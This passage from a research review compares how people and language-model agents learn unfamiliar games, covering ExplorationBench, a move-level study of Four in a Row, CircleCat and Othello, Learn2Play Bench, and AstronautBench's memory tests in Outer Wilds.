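Astra won more often in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two win rates can't be compared directly. Estimates for top human players allow a rough correction. Their odds of winning rise from 85:15 in the original to 95:5 in the sequel, a factor of about 3.4, while Astra's rise from 17:83 to 35:65, a factor of about 2.6. Knowing less about the sequel may therefore have hurt Astra's results somewhat, but its odds should have risen much less if its skill had come mainly from remembered advice about the original. This conclusion is tentative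 because the human figures are estimates and general advice about building a deck probably applies to both games.

*ExplorationBench* (September 2026) gives models invented worlds whose hidden rules contradict what familiar words and symbols normally mean. In one of these worlds, AlienCode, no model scored above 15.7% before exploring. The study found that leading models could learn such rules by experimenting, though not reliably, and that they did not always use what they had learned. Models can't retrieve these rules from their training data, so Kambhampati's retrieval argument alone can't easily explain any success. Their failures to use rules they had learned fit the second view better.

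### Students and self-improving agents

Final scores can fail to show learning, because a beginner may choose much better moves than before and still lose. Guo and colleagues therefore examined individual moves. They recruited 32 people, including master's and doctoral students, who had not recently played the game they were given. Each person played at least 11 games of Four in a Row, CircleCat or a small version of Othello. In CircleCat, the player places one wall per turn to trap a cat before it reaches the edge of the board.

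Each game has a tempting but often weak move, like the greedy move in Othello. In CircleCat, it is placing a wall right next to the cat. The researchers used a search program or another calculation to find positions where this move was clearly bad, then counted how often players chose something better. The typical person improved within the first ten games. On more detailed measures, all 12 people who played Four in a Row came to choose the best column more often, and all nine who played CircleCat got better at closing off the cat's escape routes.

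The researchers then tested four *self-improving agents*, language models with software that saves lessons after each game and supplies them to the model in the next. These agents played 128 games each, far more practice than the people had, but their gains were irregular and often disappeared.

Win rates reflect little of this difference. Between the first and last games, the typical person's win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row but stayed at 0% in Othello and 20% in CircleCat. The agents won almost no games at any stage.

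One agent's games of CircleCat show that notes can grow without changing how the agent plays. Before game 50, its strategy file included advice to seal openings shared by several escape routes. In game 50, the agent still waited until the cat was next to the edge, then blocked one exit while the cat left through another. The file grew by about a tenth after this loss. In game 51, the cat escaped through the same cell, and the file grew again.

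Another agent lost two games of Othello in a row, by 12 discs to 24 and 11 to 25, after running out of legal moves at the same two points in each. Its notes recorded this but did not identify the earlier moves that caused it. The second view explains the CircleCat losses well, since the agent had the right principle and did not apply it. The Othello losses were a failure of credit assignment, which following the existing notes more closely would not have fixed.

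That study had only 9 to 12 people play each game, and it deliberately left out agents trained on these games with reinforcement learning. *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) had 21 to 30 college students play each of several games with unfamiliar rules, and included newer models. The best student scored higher overall than any of the agents, though picking the best of up to 30 people favours the humans. The results also varied by game. Students did better in Gemforge and Grapevine, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better in Redeye and Model Auditor.

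In Model Auditor, players have to work out hidden rules. The successful agents wrote programs to infer the rules and check their predictions, but some students tested less in later rounds, perhaps because testing took too much effort. The study suggests that people may try a wider range of approaches, while agents repeat a strategy more consistently once they have found it. The narrow choice of decks in Earthborne Rangers fits this pattern.

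### Does new knowledge come from new experience?

A model that answers more questions about a game after playing it may have learned the answers by playing or already known them from training. Yu and Tian (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *AstronautBench*, which uses the video game Outer Wilds. The player explores a small solar system for about 22 minutes until the sun explodes and everything resets except the player's knowledge. The player uses that knowledge to reach new places. For example, an electrical layer blocks the way to one planet's core until the player learns that jellyfish insulate against electricity and rides through inside one.

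GPT-6.1 Sol played eight of these loops. After each one, it answered the same 164 questions about the game, and for every answer it had to cite the moment in its recorded play and the location where it had learned the fact. Two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, judged whether each answer was correct and whether the cited evidence supported it. Correct answers rose from 24 after the first loop to 44 after the eighth. The number with adequate evidence rose more slowly, from 18 or 19 to between 26 and 30, depending on the judge.

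Most of the exploration happened early:

| | After loop 3 | After loop 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34 | 44 |
| Correct answers with supporting evidence | 21–25 | 26–30 |
| Places reached | 44 | 57 |
| Rumours found (the game's clues about places) | 9 | 9 |
| Records in the model's memory | 618 | 1,046 |

After loop 3, the model found no more rumours, although its memory kept growing. Over the same period, 21 answers became correct, and 12 of them cited only evidence from earlier loops. The number of correct answers rose by only ten, so at least 11 previously correct answers stopped being correct. The model was told to write a special record whenever its memories contradicted one another, but it never wrote one.

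A model that relies on old evidence may still be learning, since a person may also understand a clue only on thinking about it again. But the model might instead have known the answer from training and searched its records for support. Yu and Tian acknowledge that both models they tested may already have known the game, and that asking for evidence reduces this problem without removing it. The judges may also have wrongly marked some answers as unsupported, because a recorded image can show the right object without its name.

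The model answered none of the ten questions about how to reach a place or get past an obstacle, which are the most useful for planning. Its controls made these answers harder to learn. It played partly through a small network trained on five hours of human play, which often failed to carry out its instructions, and otherwise had to write its controller inputs in advance. When an action fails for this reason, the model can miss the evidence that the action was meant to provide. Each version of the agent also made only one run of eight loops. Yu and Tian can't yet tell whether discovery stopped because of poor planning, unreliable controls or too little time in each loop. They propose tests that would give the agent either the missing knowledge or working controls.
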